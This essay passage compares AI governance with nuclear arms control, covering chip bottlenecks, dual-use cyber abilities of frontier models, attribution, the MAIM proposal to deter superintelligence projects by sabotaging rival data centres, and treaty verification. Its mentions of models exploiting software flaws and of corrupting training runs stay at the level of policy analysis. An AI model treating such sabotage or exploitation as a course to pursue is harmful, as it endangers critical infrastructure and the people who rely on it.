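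Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They argue that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and a rival country can match the best models within months. SecurityLab made a version of this argument when it cited the new Chinese models as a reason to doubt the June restrictions.

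The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck goes too far, since training a frontier model takes a great many chips. But physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of an ability but probably cannot prevent it.

How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. A few months is plenty of time to repair a web browser that updates itself constantly, but is much less useful to a water plant running software that nobody has updated for years. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the money on testing and repairing the systems of water plants, schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that the US government is bad at such work, which requires many agencies to cooperate, and that issuing an order to an AI company is much easier.

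### Civilian use

Civilians buy nuclear power but not nuclear warheads. Inspectors can tell the two uses of uranium apart by measuring its enrichment, which is below 5% for most reactors and about 90% for weapons. No comparable measurement distinguishes a programmer's use of Fable 5 from a hacker's, because both might ask it to find the same flaw, one to repair it and the other to exploit it.

Kahn and Horowitz, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. A rule that keeps it from dangerous users will also keep it from many harmless ones.

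Hendrycks and colleagues propose identity checks to reduce this drawback. Virologists and security companies could prove who they were and get access to abilities denied to anonymous users. Lutnick's list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 worked roughly this way.

Frontier models can also protect against the harm they cause. A software company can use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in its own software, whereas nobody can use a warhead to make a city bomb-proof. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, so restricting it would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. Their 2026 essay cites as a precedent the free tools that have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders adopted as a standard part of their work.

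Epoch AI's review makes this precedent less reassuring. Those tools were good at finding flaws, while Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them, which helps attackers more directly. It also helps defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

Gibbons also quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog" to releasing a model to the public. But she argues that, with both technologies, too much depends on one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. Her argument fit less well in June, when Amodei and Altman both needed the government's agreement to a release.

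### Attribution and deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A smuggled bomb would be harder to trace, though its material would provide clues.

Cyberattacks are much harder to trace than nuclear attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make them even harder to trace, which could tempt countries that expect to escape blame and make it harder for the victim to respond. If an attacker uses a model over the internet, the company running it may have records, but it will have none if the attacker runs stolen or downloaded weights. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of monitoring may be a reason to favour proprietary models.

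The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI therefore does not depend on tracing attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, threatens its rivals' survival. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control everyone is in danger.
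2. Its data centres are easy to sabotage. Hackers can corrupt the training or attack the cooling and power supply, and missiles can destroy the buildings if hacking fails. Putting a data centre deep underground would take years.
3. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. A government that expects this has little reason to try for a monopoly in the first place.

MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. MAD discourages countries from using weapons they already have, because the victim could still hit back, while MAIM discourages them from developing superintelligence and only works if their rivals are willing to strike first. A closer nuclear parallel is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for covert sabotage. For MAIM to work, governments would have to judge correctly how close a rival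 was to superintelligence, and the rival would have to accept the sabotage without starting a war.

The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* calls the analogy provocative and treats it as a reason for international governance, because it is too dangerous to wait and see how destructive a MAIM catastrophe would be. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on which projects are unacceptable, but they assume that deterrence can begin without a treaty.

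MAIM also has little to do with the models Ratcliffe was discussing. Hendrycks and colleagues classify even a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as "subnuclear", because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. By that standard, Mythos 5's hacking ability would not give the United States power comparable to that of a nuclear arsenal.

Even a much larger AI lead might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some theorists think advanced AI could locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, allowing one strike to destroy them. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If the president had any doubt,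 China could still deter an attack. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also warned that AI could encourage arms races and leave leaders dangerously little time to decide.

### Verification

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI agreements with a dispute over nuclear inspections. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted about seven visits a year to suspicious sites and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

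An AI treaty's limits might also have to apply to things that outsiders can detect. Satellites can spot large data centres, and cameras can show whether the chips are still there. But a country could say that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a more powerful model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect the code on site and report only whether the country was complying, without revealing its secrets. They call this "speculative but increasingly plausible".

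Narayanan and Kapoor object that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. This is a strong objection to any treaty meant to keep today's AI abilities from spreading, because reproducing them will take less and less computing power. It is weaker against an agreement to slow the most advanced models, which still need very large data centres. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for the second kind of agreement.

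In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework, as it was with nuclear weapons. The United States would struggle to promise China inspections of American data centres while its own officials relied largely on companies' consent to examine their models.
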